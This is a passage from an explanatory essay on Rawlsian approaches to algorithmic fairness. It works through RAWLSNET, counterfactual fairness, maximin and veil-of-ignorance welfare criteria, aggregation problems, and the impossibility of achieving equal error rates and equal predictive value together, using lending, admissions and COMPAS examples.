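Under the old policy, less talented rich people do better than talented poor people. Suppose the college leaves its policy for rich applicants alone and looks for new admission rates for poor applicants, p for those who pass and f for those who fail. The condition gives one equation for each level of talent:

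0.2 + 0.5(0.6p + 0.4f) = 0.46

0.2 + 0.5(0.2p + 0.8f) = 0.38

The solution is p = 68% and f = 28%. The equations are linear because every route to a job passes through the admissions decision only once, so the unknown probabilities are never multiplied together. They are also linear in larger networks, which need one equation for each combination of justifying and sensitive features.

The college may not have room for this policy. If the four columns contain equal numbers of people, it would have to admit 37% of applicants instead of 25%. If it admitted only 25%, it could still satisfy FEO by admitting about 28% of the rich applicants who pass, 47% of the poor applicants who pass and 24% of the poor applicants who fail. Talented people of either class would then have a 39% chance of a good job. If it had room for fewer than 10% of applicants, no policy would satisfy FEO, because poor people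 need a 20% chance of college to have the same chance of a good job as rich people who have no chance of college.

Capacity limits are also linear, so the system handles them by solving a linear program. When no exact solution exists, it looks for the closest approximation. In Liu and colleagues' admissions example, a 50% cap on admissions made FEO unattainable, but the best available policy left much smaller gaps than the original policy.

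### Results in four examples

Besides the admissions example, Liu and colleagues tried the method on student records from India, a synthetic IBM personnel dataset, and an invented model of election campaigns. In the student records, sex is the sensitive feature, an early school test score stands in for talent, and a salary above the median counts as good. The system changes who gets internships. In the IBM data, education stands in for talent, a recent promotion counts as the good position, and the system changes employees' work-life balance, on the assumption that employers can influence it.

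| Stand-in for talent | Men before | Women before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: high score | 61.87% | 33.89% | 47.76% |
| Students: low score | 50.86% | 30.59% | 43.06% |
| IBM: below college | 36.27% | 37.17% | 32.61% |
| IBM: college | 36.27% | 37.17% | 32.61% |
| IBM: bachelor's | 41.79% | 39.87% | 43.04% |
| IBM: master's | 40.19% | 40.73% | 38.33% |
| IBM: doctorate | 40.19% | 36.51% | 34.80% |

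The "after" figures are calculated from the altered networks, so they show what would happen if the networks were right. Among high-scoring students, men's chances of a good salary fall by 14 percentage points and women's rise by 14. Before the change, even low-scoring men did better than high-scoring women.

The IBM result is harder to defend. At four of the five education levels, both sexes end up with a lower chance of promotion than either had before. Women without a college education started less than one point ahead of men at the same level. Closing that gap lowers the men's chance by 3.7 points and the women's by 4.6. This is levelling down, and it can happen because the equation requires equal chances without requiring good ones. A designer could add the condition that nobody's chances may fall, which is also linear, but there might then be no exact solution.

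In the campaign model, leadership skill is the justifying feature, a family history in politics is the sensitive feature, and the system changes who gets campaign funding. The model has no exact solution, because seven of the eight funding probabilities would have to be greater than one. The closest valid policy minimises the squared differences between the chances that should be equal. Among good leaders, it raises the chance of election from 42.3% to 62.6% for people without a political family and lowers it from 74.1% to 68.2% for people with one, which narrows the gap from nearly 32 points to under 6.

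The method may also fill more positions than exist. In these results, outsiders at both levels of leadership gain more than three times as many points as insiders lose. Unless insiders heavily outnumber outsiders, the new policy elects more people than the old one, though the number of seats has presumably not changed. The invented college example has the same problem. Its first new policy raises the share of people with good jobs from 36% to 42%, because the network applies the old hiring rate to the extra graduates. If the number of good jobs is fixed, those graduates compete with everyone else, and the rates in the hiring table will change. RAWLSNET can limit the number of college places or jobs, but limiting jobs doesn't account for how competition would change the value of a degree.

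### Nobody can observe talent

Liu and colleagues say that talent is not directly observable. Early test scores may be the best stand-in available, but they already reflect a child's home life, which depends partly on class. The researchers therefore warn that the measure of talent may reintroduce the bias the system is meant to remove.

In the college example, suppose a reformer treats the test as a measure of talent and gives everyone who passes a 60% chance of a good job and everyone who fails a 20% chance, whatever their class. The equation then holds exactly, with test results as J. But talented rich people pass 80% of the time and talented poor people 60%, so their chances of a good job are 52% and 44%.

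Education is a much worse measure of talent than an early test score, because unequal schooling is one of the main things FEO is supposed to correct. In the IBM data, someone who never went to college for lack of money counts as less talented, so the equation allows that person a lower chance of promotion. Liu and colleagues also include ambition in their definition, but none of the four examples has a variable for it. Adding one would not solve the problem, since ambition also depends partly on family.

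Arif Khan and colleagues suggest approximating native talent by people's rank within their own group, as Roemer does for effort. This removes the effect of upbringing on a group's average, but it works only if talent has the same distribution in every group. It also can't correct for differences within a group, such as one poor child having an excellent teacher when others don't.

Liu and colleagues make the same assumption about race, sex and other sensitive features, and call it extremely plausible and perhaps morally obligatory. It has a strong consequence. If J has the same distribution in every group, then

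P(Q | s) = Σ P(Q | j) P(j | s) = Σ P(Q | j) P(j) = P(Q),

where the sums run over all values of j. FEO therefore implies demographic parity in good jobs, and unequal shares of good jobs are enough to show that a society falls short of it. Nobody has to measure talent to find this out. Without the assumption, someone could defend almost any gap by claiming that talent differs between the groups, and data that don't record talent could not refute the claim.

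The assumption seems safer for race and sex than for class. If talented people tend to get better positions, and children inherit even a little of their parents' talent, talent will be somewhat more common in the higher classes. The equation could still hold, but parity would no longer follow from it.

Parity is also not enough for FEO. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that meets its target for women by admitting only those who faced few barriers. A job lottery satisfies both parity and Liu and colleagues' equation, since everyone has the same chance. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) objects that hiring by lottery "feels far from fair", and adds that measurements of an AI system can't capture everything in Rawls's principle. Liu and colleagues can answer part of this, because they keep formal equality in hiring,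 which rules out the lottery, and also change access to education. But their method can change only the decisions that someone has included in the network.

### Would the decision have been different?

Counterfactual fairness looks for an answer at the level of the individual. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let X be the person's observed features, and let U be background factors that group membership does not influence. The definition requires, for every outcome y and every alternative group g′, that

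P(Ŷ_{G←g}(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′}(U) = y | X = x, G = g).

The subscript G←g′ means we set the person's group to g′ and let everything that depends on it change too. For example, if a woman would have had a different CV as a man, her counterfactual has that CV.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), by Valério, Zerva and colleagues, gives the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, in a country where being a local adds 0.2 to income on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumed equation is income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and U is a person's own background factor. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U must be 0.2. Changing N to 0 and keeping U at 0.2 gives him an income of 0.7 as an immigrant. The authority treats him fairly only if its model gives the same prediction for both incomes.

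The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only facts that group membership does not influence. Leaving group membership out of the data may not be enough, and can make the result less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and that people of one race also prefer them for reasons unrelated to driving. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge people of that race. In a simple linear version of the example, an insurer that uses both race and car color can separate the two reasons for choosing red and charge only for aggressive driving.

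Some perfectly accurate predictions also violate counterfactual fairness. If race affects whether people repay loans, for instance because prejudiced employers refuse to hire people of some races, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly violates the definition. The employer in the earlier example who hired everyone with training satisfied equalised odds but violates counterfactual fairness if class is the protected attribute, because some of the poor people would have received training if they had been rich. In these cases counterfactual fairness is closer to Rawls's principle than any comparison of error rates is.

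Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on survey data about 21,790 American law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades and thought that race and sex influenced both grades and entrance scores. One of their models assumes that a hidden variable, called knowledge, affects all the scores and has the same distribution for every race and both sexes. The model estimates each student's knowledge from the scores and uses only that estimate to predict grades. Another model measures how far each student's scores are above or below those predicted from race and sex. A student with a grade average of 3.5 in a group that averages 3.2 then counts the same as one with 3.7 in a group that averages 3.4.

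| Model | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Scores relative to group average | 0.918 |
| Hidden knowledge only | 0.929 |

The fairest models had errors about 5–6% larger than the most accurate one. This difference is hard to interpret because the errors measure how far predictions fall from first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues themselves consider biased.

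Knowledge plays the same role here as talent does in RAWLSNET, and equality between groups is again assumed. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about causes and random noise, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of a hidden variable. If that variable is talent and ambition, this is Liu and colleagues' equation applied to a prediction instead of a job.

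This also helps with a dispute over how much the causal approach adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) defends the view in its title. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) replies that a predictor can easily satisfy demographic parity while treating individuals unfairly in the counterfactual sense. When the hidden variable is equally distributed across groups, parity at each of its levels implies parity overall, by the algebra given above for talent. The example of the university that admits only the luckiest women shows that the reverse doesn't hold. The 2024 paper therefore seems right to reject equivalence.

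### How close is counterfactual fairness to equality of opportunity?

The philosophers Castro, O'Brien and Schwan argue in *Fairness and Machine Fairness* that counterfactual fairness is neither necessary nor sufficient for substantive equality of opportunity. Substantive equality of opportunity, as they use the term, means that competition is open and based on merit, and that everyone has enough opportunity to develop the qualifications needed.

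To show that counterfactual fairness isn't sufficient, they imagine two racially integrated high schools with randomly assigned students. One offers excellent pre-law courses and the other offers none. A law school admits people who passed such courses. Race has no influence on who took them, so the policy is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but half of the students never had the opportunity to take them.

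To show that counterfactual fairness isn't necessary for equality of opportunity, Castro and colleagues imagine an internship that requires fluent Spanish. Every student had the chance to study Spanish at school, but many Hispanic students speak it at home and didn't need the class. Some of them would not be fluent if they had not been Hispanic, so a language test violates counterfactual fairness. Castro and colleagues think the test is still compatible with equality of opportunity, because everyone could have learned the language.

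Both cases depend on the word "sufficient", whereas Rawls requires equal prospects. Random assignment gave rich and poor children the same chance of attending the better school, so the first case satisfies a strict reading of FEO. The second might well violate it, since family background affects who gets the internship. Counterfactual fairness therefore fits Rawls somewhat better than it fits the principle that Castro and colleagues chose.

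However, counterfactual fairness fits Rawls's principle only if class is among the protected attributes, and most applications protect race or sex. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) does apply the idea to class, by asking how someone from a wealthy background would have performed on a test if they had come from a poor one. A defender of counterfactual fairness could also protect the high school a person attended, which would deal with the first case. But then a theory of justice has to supply the list of attributes. Like equalised odds, the definition constrains only the prediction, so meeting it does not improve the schools that left some applicants unprepared.

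### Different causes, different verdicts

RAWLSNET and counterfactual fairness both depend on a correct account of what causes what. A Bayesian network can describe past data accurately and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose students who had internships earned more because ambitious students were more likely to apply for them. Giving internships to other students might then do little for their salaries, although the network would predict a large gain.

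Kusner and colleagues admit that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* acknowledges that models that match on all observations and experiments can still differ on which predictors are fair.

Valério and colleagues measured how much such assumptions matter. They invented a dataset with two groups and two other variables, and trained three classifiers on it. When they assumed that group membership could influence both variables, they estimated that about 58–60% of the people rejected in one group would have been accepted as members of the other. With the same data and classifiers, the estimate was below 1% when they assumed that group membership could not influence one of the variables. With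 no assumptions about the order of causes, the estimates were about 21%, with margins of error that ran from zero to 60% or more.

The researchers got firmer results from real data once they added some basic knowledge about cause and effect. For the Broward County court records, they assumed that race, age and sex can influence a criminal record, but not the reverse. They then estimated that 27–42% of the white defendants whom their models rated unlikely to reoffend would have been rated likely to reoffend if they had been black, although the models did not use race. For American census data on income, a similar assumption turned an uncertain finding of no discrimination into a confident finding of discrimination against women.

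In *Causal Humility* (2026), Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran three standard programs for discovering causes on the same census data. One found that sex affected salary directly and through several other variables, including marital status and working hours. Another found a direct effect of sex but no path from race to salary. The third could establish a path to salary only from marital status. Zanna and colleagues point out that a missing path doesn't show that race has no effect, since the data contain no direct record of discrimination or inherited wealth. They recommend that auditors report such questions as unresolved.

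*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) avoids the problem by auditing credit decisions without a causal diagram, matching applicants from different groups who have similar merit. But matching on qualifications that people already have moves the audit back towards formal equality. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead describes a fictitious world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. RAWLSNET's altered networks describe a world closer to the real one, in which class still affects test scores and hiring but a changed admissions policy offsets the effect. Researchers can draw artificial data from such a network to test whether an algorithm introduces unfairness even when the data are fair.

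Liu and colleagues recommend caution when using RAWLSNET for policy advice. They imagine political scientists who want to reduce the influence of class on test scores and have several networks that fit their evidence. The scientists could use RAWLSNET to find the best policy in each network. If extra training for poor children worked in all of them, that would support adopting it. If it worked in some and failed badly in others, they would need more research first.

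## Does helping the worst-off group most satisfy Rawls?

Nobody can observe talent, so many computer scientists have turned to maximin, a Rawlsian rule that does not require measuring it. Maximin means choosing whatever does most for the worst-off people, and it comes from Rawls's difference principle, not from fair equality of opportunity (FEO). As Edward notes in *Objections to John Rawls's difference principle* (2021), the difference principle applies only once basic liberties and FEO are secure, so a gain for the worst-off group can't make up for unfair opportunities.

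Suppose a country can organise job training in two ways. If most places go to children of the rich, people from rich families earn $70,000 on average and people from poor families $50,000. If access is equal, training costs more to run and both groups average $48,000. Maximin favours unequal access, because the worse-off group earns $2,000 more. If talent and willingness are the same in both classes, the priority Rawls gives FEO favours equal access. His exception for inequalities that enlarge the opportunities of people who have fewer doesn't apply, because extra income is not an opportunity of that kind. Someone who shares Arneson's doubts about FEO's priority may still prefer the higher incomes. That would be a reason to give up the priority, but unequal training would still not satisfy FEO.

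### Choosing a model without knowing who you will be

Rawls argued for his principles with a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or other personal characteristics. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) ask designers to choose prediction models in a similar way. Designers imagine being one of the people the model will judge, without knowing which one, and pick the model they would prefer in that position.

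They illustrate this with four models that give different benefits to five people. The last column shows their welfare measure, explained below, with α = 0.5.

| Model | Benefits | Average | Lowest | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.996 |

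A rule that looks only at inequality prefers A to D, although four of the five people do clearly better under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. To avoid this, Heidari and colleagues train the model to

minimise L(h) subject to (1/n) Σ bᵢ^α ≥ τ, with 0 < α < 1.

Here L(h) is the model's prediction loss, bᵢ is the benefit to person i, and τ is the lowest acceptable level of welfare. Because α is below 1, an extra unit of benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. If two models have the same average benefit, the one that distributes it more equally scores higher on this measure, but a less equal model can still score higher if its average is high enough.

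Maximin would rank A above D because 0.8 is more than 0.78, so this is not maximin. The same family of rules extends to negative α (with a minus sign in front of bᵢ^α). As α falls, the rules give more weight to the lowest benefits, but they reach maximin only in the limit as α goes to minus infinity.

Rawls's veil hides even the probability of being any given person, so a designer who assumes an equal chance of being anyone is closer to the economist John Harsanyi than to Rawls. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. Philosophers still dispute what people behind Rawls's veil would choose. Johan Gustafsson argues that they would reject the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism.

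Neither version of the veil supports criteria such as equalised odds. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) compare such criteria with the veil approach and conclude that the two are fundamentally different. Equalised odds compares statistics between groups, whereas someone behind a veil cares about how well off they are likely to be.

Heidari and colleagues tested their constraint on the COMPAS data. They gave a benefit of 0 to people who wrongly received the unfavourable prediction, 1 to everyone the model classified correctly, and 1.5 to people who wrongly received the favourable one. As they raised τ, inequality between individuals and the gaps in error rates between races fell, but so did accuracy. The gaps in error rates fell partly because, with these benefits, welfare is highest when everyone gets the favourable prediction, and at that point no gap can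 remain.

In the lending example, which policy scores best depends on the benefit values. With the COMPAS values and α = 0.8, the original lender has a welfare score of 0.89. Correcting it to meet the equal opportunity criterion lowers the score to 0.80, and approving all 200 applicants raises it to 1.21. But under these values, a loan is most valuable to someone who can't repay it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, assume more plausibly that such a loan does harm. If a bad loan counts as 0.5 instead of 1.5, the original lender scores 0.83, higher than the 0.77 for approving everyone.

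### Maximising the worst group's average

The paper that derived equalised odds from the economists' formula, published in 2019, also proposes a measure closer to maximin. In it, Heidari and colleagues start from Roemer's idea of comparing people by their rank within their own group. At each rank π, the best model is the one that does most for whichever group fares worst at that rank. Usually no single model is best at every rank, so they first average over the ranks and choose the model h that achieves

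max over h of min over g of ∫ v_g(π, h) dπ,

where v_g(π, h) is the expected utility of people at rank π in group g. The integral is just the group's average utility. In practice, then, the method maximises

min over g of (1/n_g) Σ uᵢ, subject to L(h) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the n_g members of group g, uᵢ is each member's utility and ε is the most prediction error the designer will accept.

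The averaging makes the method easy to use, since nobody has to measure effort or decide what each person deserves. But it also removes the comparison between equally deserving people, which is most of what equality of opportunity requires. For example, if approval is the utility, lending to someone who will default raises the group's average as much as lending to someone who will repay. Heidari and colleagues describe the measure as inspired by luck egalitarianism, not as FEO, and trace the idea of putting the worst-off first to the difference principle.

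They tried the method on data about 1,994 American communities, described by 101 features such as family income and police numbers. A linear model predicted each community's rate of violent crime, which they rescaled so that 1 is the best outcome and 0 the worst. They treated communities where most residents were not white as the protected group. Writing y for the actual outcome and ŷ for the predicted one, their utility functions simplify to

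u = 1 − 0.5ŷ(1 − y) for mostly white communities, and

u = 1 − y + ŷ(2 + 3y) for the others.

Heidari and colleagues say they made up these functions for illustration. They compared their method with one that makes predictions as favourable as possible overall, within the same error limit. That alternative quickly closed the gaps between the groups' prediction errors, but the worse-off group's average utility was very low. Their method raised that average as they relaxed the error limit, but the gaps widened. They conclude that enforcing the wrong fairness measure can be devastating for a disadvantaged group.

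The invented functions produce much of this result. For example, a community where y is 0.8 and the prediction is exactly right has a utility of 0.92 if it is mostly white and 3.72 if it is not. So when predictions are reasonably accurate, the mostly white communities are the worse-off group in the experiment. Their utility also falls when predictions become more favourable, so a method that makes predictions more favourable was bound to do badly. The experiment confirms that closing gaps in error and raising the lowest utility are different aims, but it provides no evidence about what happens to real neighbourhoods.

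### Minimising the worst error

A simpler version of maximin avoids invented utilities by treating prediction error as the harm. It looks for the model that achieves

min over h of max over g of P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = g),

which is the lowest possible error rate for the group with the highest one. Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, present Rawls's theory as a foundation for correcting algorithmic bias in this general spirit.

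In the lending example, the original classifier misclassifies 20% of Group A and 22% of Group B. No adjustment of its yes/no decisions can bring Group B's error rate below 22%, so minimax error leaves the classifier unchanged, despite the 30-point gap in true positive rates. The rule doesn't account for this gap because it treats refusing someone who would repay as no worse than approving someone who would default.

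*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) uses Rawls at an earlier stage, to decide what to measure. The designer identifies the most vulnerable group, then chooses the measure that affects it most. For Group B, that would be the true positive rate if wrongful refusals hurt the group most, or the false positive rate if unaffordable loans do more damage.

All these group methods require someone to record who belongs to which group. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) developed a method for data without such records. It achieves

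min over h of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(h)], subject to D(Q‖P) ≤ r.

P is the actual population and ℓ is the loss from a prediction. Q is a reweighted population in which some people count more than others, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. With r = 0, the method minimises the ordinary average loss. A larger r lets more weight fall on the people the model serves worst.

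If a group makes up a share s of the population, setting r to 1/s − 1 is enough to allow a Q that consists only of that group. For a group of 20%, r would be 4. The worst-case loss over Q is then at least as high as the group's average loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the group's average loss without anyone knowing who is in the group. The method can go wrong because it also gives extra weight to cases that are predicted poorly for other reasons, such as mistakes in the recorded labels.

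Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that people can leave. If a speech recogniser works badly for speakers with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next version is trained on less data from them and works even worse for them. In a test of text autocompletion, minority users were more satisfied with their method than with ordinary training.

### Levelling down in the lending example

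Maximin avoids the levelling-down objection to equality, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named. A society can become equal by making the better-off worse off, even if nobody gains. If equality is valuable in itself, that change seems to be an improvement in at least one respect, which critics find hard to believe. Weerts and colleagues apply the objection to the randomised thresholds that Hardt and colleagues use to satisfy equalised odds.

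It also applies to the corrected lender from the earlier example. The last row of this table adds a maximin rule, which raises the lower of the two true positive rates as far as possible without exceeding the 57 mistakes that result from the equal opportunity criterion.

| | Group A repayers approved (of 60) | Group B repayers approved (of 30) | Group B defaulters approved (of 70) | Total mistakes |
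|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 48 | 15 | 7 | 42 |
| Equal opportunity criterion | 30 | 15 | 7 | 57 |
| Equalised odds | about 31 | about 15.5 | about 9 | about 57.7 |
| Maximin, at most 57 mistakes | 48 | about 20 | about 27 | 57 |

Unlike the two rules that equalise rates, maximin changes nothing for Group A. It uses the extra mistakes to approve about a third of the Group B applicants the classifier refused, which raises Group B's true positive rate from 50% to about 66%.

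Levelling down is less extreme when the lender has scores. In the earlier example with four levels of risk, the equal opportunity criterion produced a true positive rate of 72% in both groups and about 52 mistakes. With the same number of mistakes, the lender could keep Group A's true positive rate at 80% and raise Group B's to 76% by approving 26 of the Group B applicants who have a 30% chance of repaying. Creditworthy people in both groups would do better than with equal rates.

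But about 18 of those 26 borrowers would default. With only yes/no decisions, maximin also approves about 20 more defaulters in Group B than the equal opportunity criterion does. If default ruins people's credit, maximin applied to true positive rates could leave Group B worse off as a whole. Applying maximin to a measure of welfare that counts this harm would fix this, but it brings back the problem of choosing the numbers.

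Maximin can also be harsh on people outside the worst-off group. If the only choice were between the original classifier and equalised odds, maximin would require equalised odds, because Group B's true positive rate rises from 50% to about 52%. It would require this even though Group A would lose about 17 loans and Group B would gain only half a loan.

### Is maximin the right attitude to risk?

Rawls did not recommend maximin for uncertain choices in general. He thought it suited the original position, where people can't estimate probabilities, have little to gain above the minimum that maximin secures, and might otherwise face an intolerable life. Ulrik Franke argues that few decisions about algorithms have all these features. A lender can estimate its error rates and change its software next month if the results are bad. Someone who dislikes a recommended film can stop watching, so a good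 recommender should take risks. Franke thinks maximin better suits high-level decisions, such as international agreements on AI, whose effects may be grave and hard to reverse. He also notes that error rates are themselves probabilities, so designers behind a strict Rawlsian veil could not compare them.

The natural reply is to use a rule between averaging and maximin, and the welfare family in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* supplies many such rules. Suppose a designer applies them to the two groups' true positive rates, counting the groups equally, and compares the original classifier with equalised odds. The original scores higher for every α above about −22, where a lower α gives the worse-off group more priority. A designer can therefore give that group a great deal of priority without giving up 17 loans to gain half a loan.

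The mathematics doesn't determine α. Franke's argument suggests moving closer to maximin when mistakes are grave and permanent, as in medical care, and closer to averaging when they are small and frequent. People's judgements offer some support for leaning towards the worst-off. Researchers quoted in the science magazine Nautilus report that participants in their experiments most often wanted AI to follow a rule that puts the worst-off first. The researchers add that experiments can't replace democratic decisions.

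### Who counts, and who is worst off?

Franke also objects that an algorithm affects many people it never classifies. The COMPAS study assigned benefits only to defendants, but a court's decisions also affect taxpayers and future victims of crime. If the person behind the veil might turn out to be a victim, releasing every defendant no longer looks best. Rawls did not have to decide whose interests to include, because his principles cover a whole society.

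Even with the boundary settled, it may be unclear who is worst off. Franke uses the example of a mutual insurance company, which its customers own. Suppose each customer has a 5% chance of losing $1,000 and pays a premium of $50. The worst-off customer is one who suffers the loss and whose valid claim the company rejects. That customer loses $1,050, but would have lost only $1,000 without insurance. Applying maximin to individuals would therefore require abolishing the insurance, even though every customer wanted it.

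Rawls can avoid this result because his least advantaged are a group within the normal range of society, not whoever has the worst luck. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that he meant the difference principle to consider the total or average benefit to a group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. Because the 2019 measure averages within groups, it is in one respect closer to Rawls than a rule that considers only the lowest individual benefit.

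Helping the worst-off group departs further from Rawls in its choice of groups. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, stresses that the difference principle concerns people with the least income or wealth, not groups defined by race or sex. A method that helps the worst-off racial group might mostly help its richer members. Silva also thinks that Rawls's theory is unsuited to judging single cases of biased AI, and prefers Iris Marion Young's account of how social structures disadvantage some groups. Racial inequality matters whether or not the difference principle covers it, but if it does not, the argument for helping the worst-off racial group needs a different basis.

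### Does maximin excuse unequal technology?

Anna Katrine Jørgensen and Anders Søgaard object that maximin permits too much inequality. They describe a Danish speech recogniser trained on recordings of people aged 20 to 30 from the largest cities. It worked well for young city-dwellers but very badly for many others. Developers often defend starting with such users on the grounds that their fast feedback speeds up progress for everybody. Jørgensen and Søgaard think developers can use the difference principle to justify this practice, even though the promised benefits often never reach other users. They would require roughly equal performance across groups, with exceptions for special needs such as dyslexia.

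They give three reasons for caring about the gap between groups as well as the lowest level of performance. People who get a worse service may leave, and then developers collect even less data about them. A large gap can also suggest that the model relies on patterns peculiar to one group, which may fail when its users change. Early users' enthusiastic reviews also raise expectations, so later users feel more let down if the product works less well for them.

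Jørgensen and Søgaard's main charge seems misdirected. The difference principle allows an inequality only if the worst-off actually do better than they would under any alternative, so a promise of future benefits is not enough. By their own account, that condition often fails. Strict equality would also let the Danish developers comply by making the recogniser worse for young people in cities. The three reasons are stronger, but they mostly show that gaps harm the worst-off over time. A maximin rule applied over a long enough period would include that harm, and Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method to prevent the cycle of departing users.

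### Fair systems do not guarantee a fair total

Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that a society can satisfy the difference principle in each system and still fail to satisfy it overall. In an invented example, a city uses one program to allocate housing support and another to allocate training grants, and each can run in an equal or an unequal way.

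| | Benefit to Group A | Benefit to Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, unequal | 9 | 3 |
| Housing, equal | 4 | 4 |
| Training, unequal | 3 | 9 |
| Training, equal | 4 | 4 |

Under maximin, the city chooses the equal version of each program, because the worst-off group receives 4 in that version and 3 in the unequal one. Each group then receives 8 in total, but would have received 12 if the city had chosen both unequal versions.

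Repeated decisions can have the same effect on individuals. Suppose one policy always gives people 2, while another gives them 1 or 5 with equal chances. The first policy is the maximin choice every time. After 20 independent decisions, it gives everyone 40. The risky policy gives people 60 on average, and fewer than 1% of them end up with less than 40.

Both examples depend on bad results in one place being offset by good results elsewhere. If Group B received the smaller benefit of 3 from both unequal programs, choosing the equal versions would raise its total from 6 to 8. Real disadvantages often accumulate, since a poor credit record can affect where someone lives and works. Using maximin in each system is therefore safest when the same people keep losing and most wasteful when different people lose each time. A designer who sees only one system can't tell which situation applies.

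Rawls called the difference principle "a macro, not a micro principle". Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that it still applies to some AI systems because they now help run the institutions that shape people's lives. He thinks justice therefore requires attention to these systems' effects on the worst-off. This rebuts the claim that Rawls is irrelevant to AI, but it doesn't solve the aggregation problem, because a society still has to judge its institutions by their combined effect.

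*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, agrees that local fairness is not enough and suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may do more. Such policies suit the difference principle because they act directly on income across society. FEO would still require more, because a poor child with a basic income may have a much smaller chance of becoming an engineer than an equally talented rich child.

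## Why can equal error rates and equal predictive value not both hold?

Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups, and equal predictive value requires approved borrowers in each group to be equally likely to repay. When groups repay at different base rates, almost no lender can satisfy both. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved this for yes/no decisions, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for scores. Both papers responded to the dispute over COMPAS, in which one side cited error rates and the other cited predictive values.

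### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of n applicants with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. The lender approves n × p × TPR repayers and n × (1 − p) × FPR defaulters. Since PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, the lender approves (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters for every repayer it approves. Therefore

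(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from how the rates are defined, so it holds for a loan officer's hunches as well as for an algorithm.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example improves its decisions about Group B until both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a positive predictive value of 6/7.

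| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Positive predictive value | 48/56 = 6/7 | 24/28 = 6/7 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 40 (20%) | 4 of 70 (about 5.7%) |

To raise Group B's false positive rate to 20%, the lender would have to approve 14 defaulters, and the predictive value would fall to 24/38, or about 63%. To keep the predictive value at 6/7, the lender would also have to approve 84 repayers, but the group has only 30.

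The equal opportunity criterion alone is compatible with equal predictive value, since the table satisfies both. But the lender may not be able to predict repayment well enough to achieve this. In Group A, a repayer is four times as likely as a defaulter to get a loan, and in Group B, a repayer has to be 14 times as likely. With the earlier four-level risk score, the lender could reach a predictive value of 6/7 in Group B only by approving about seven people, which would lower the true positive rate there to 20%.

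The conflict disappears if base rates are equal, because everything on the right of the identity is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if PPV is 100%, because the lender then approves no defaulters and both false positive rates are zero. A perfect classifier meets this condition, as does an extremely cautious one that approves half the repayers in each group and nobody else. However, few lenders can be certain that a particular applicant will repay.

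### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions for a score. Calibration within groups requires the score to be accurate as a probability, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 70% would repay. Balance for the positive class requires repayers to have the same average score in every group, and balance for the negative class requires the same of defaulters. The two balance conditions extend equalised odds from decisions to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

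A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which means y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x).

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the last equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores 0%.

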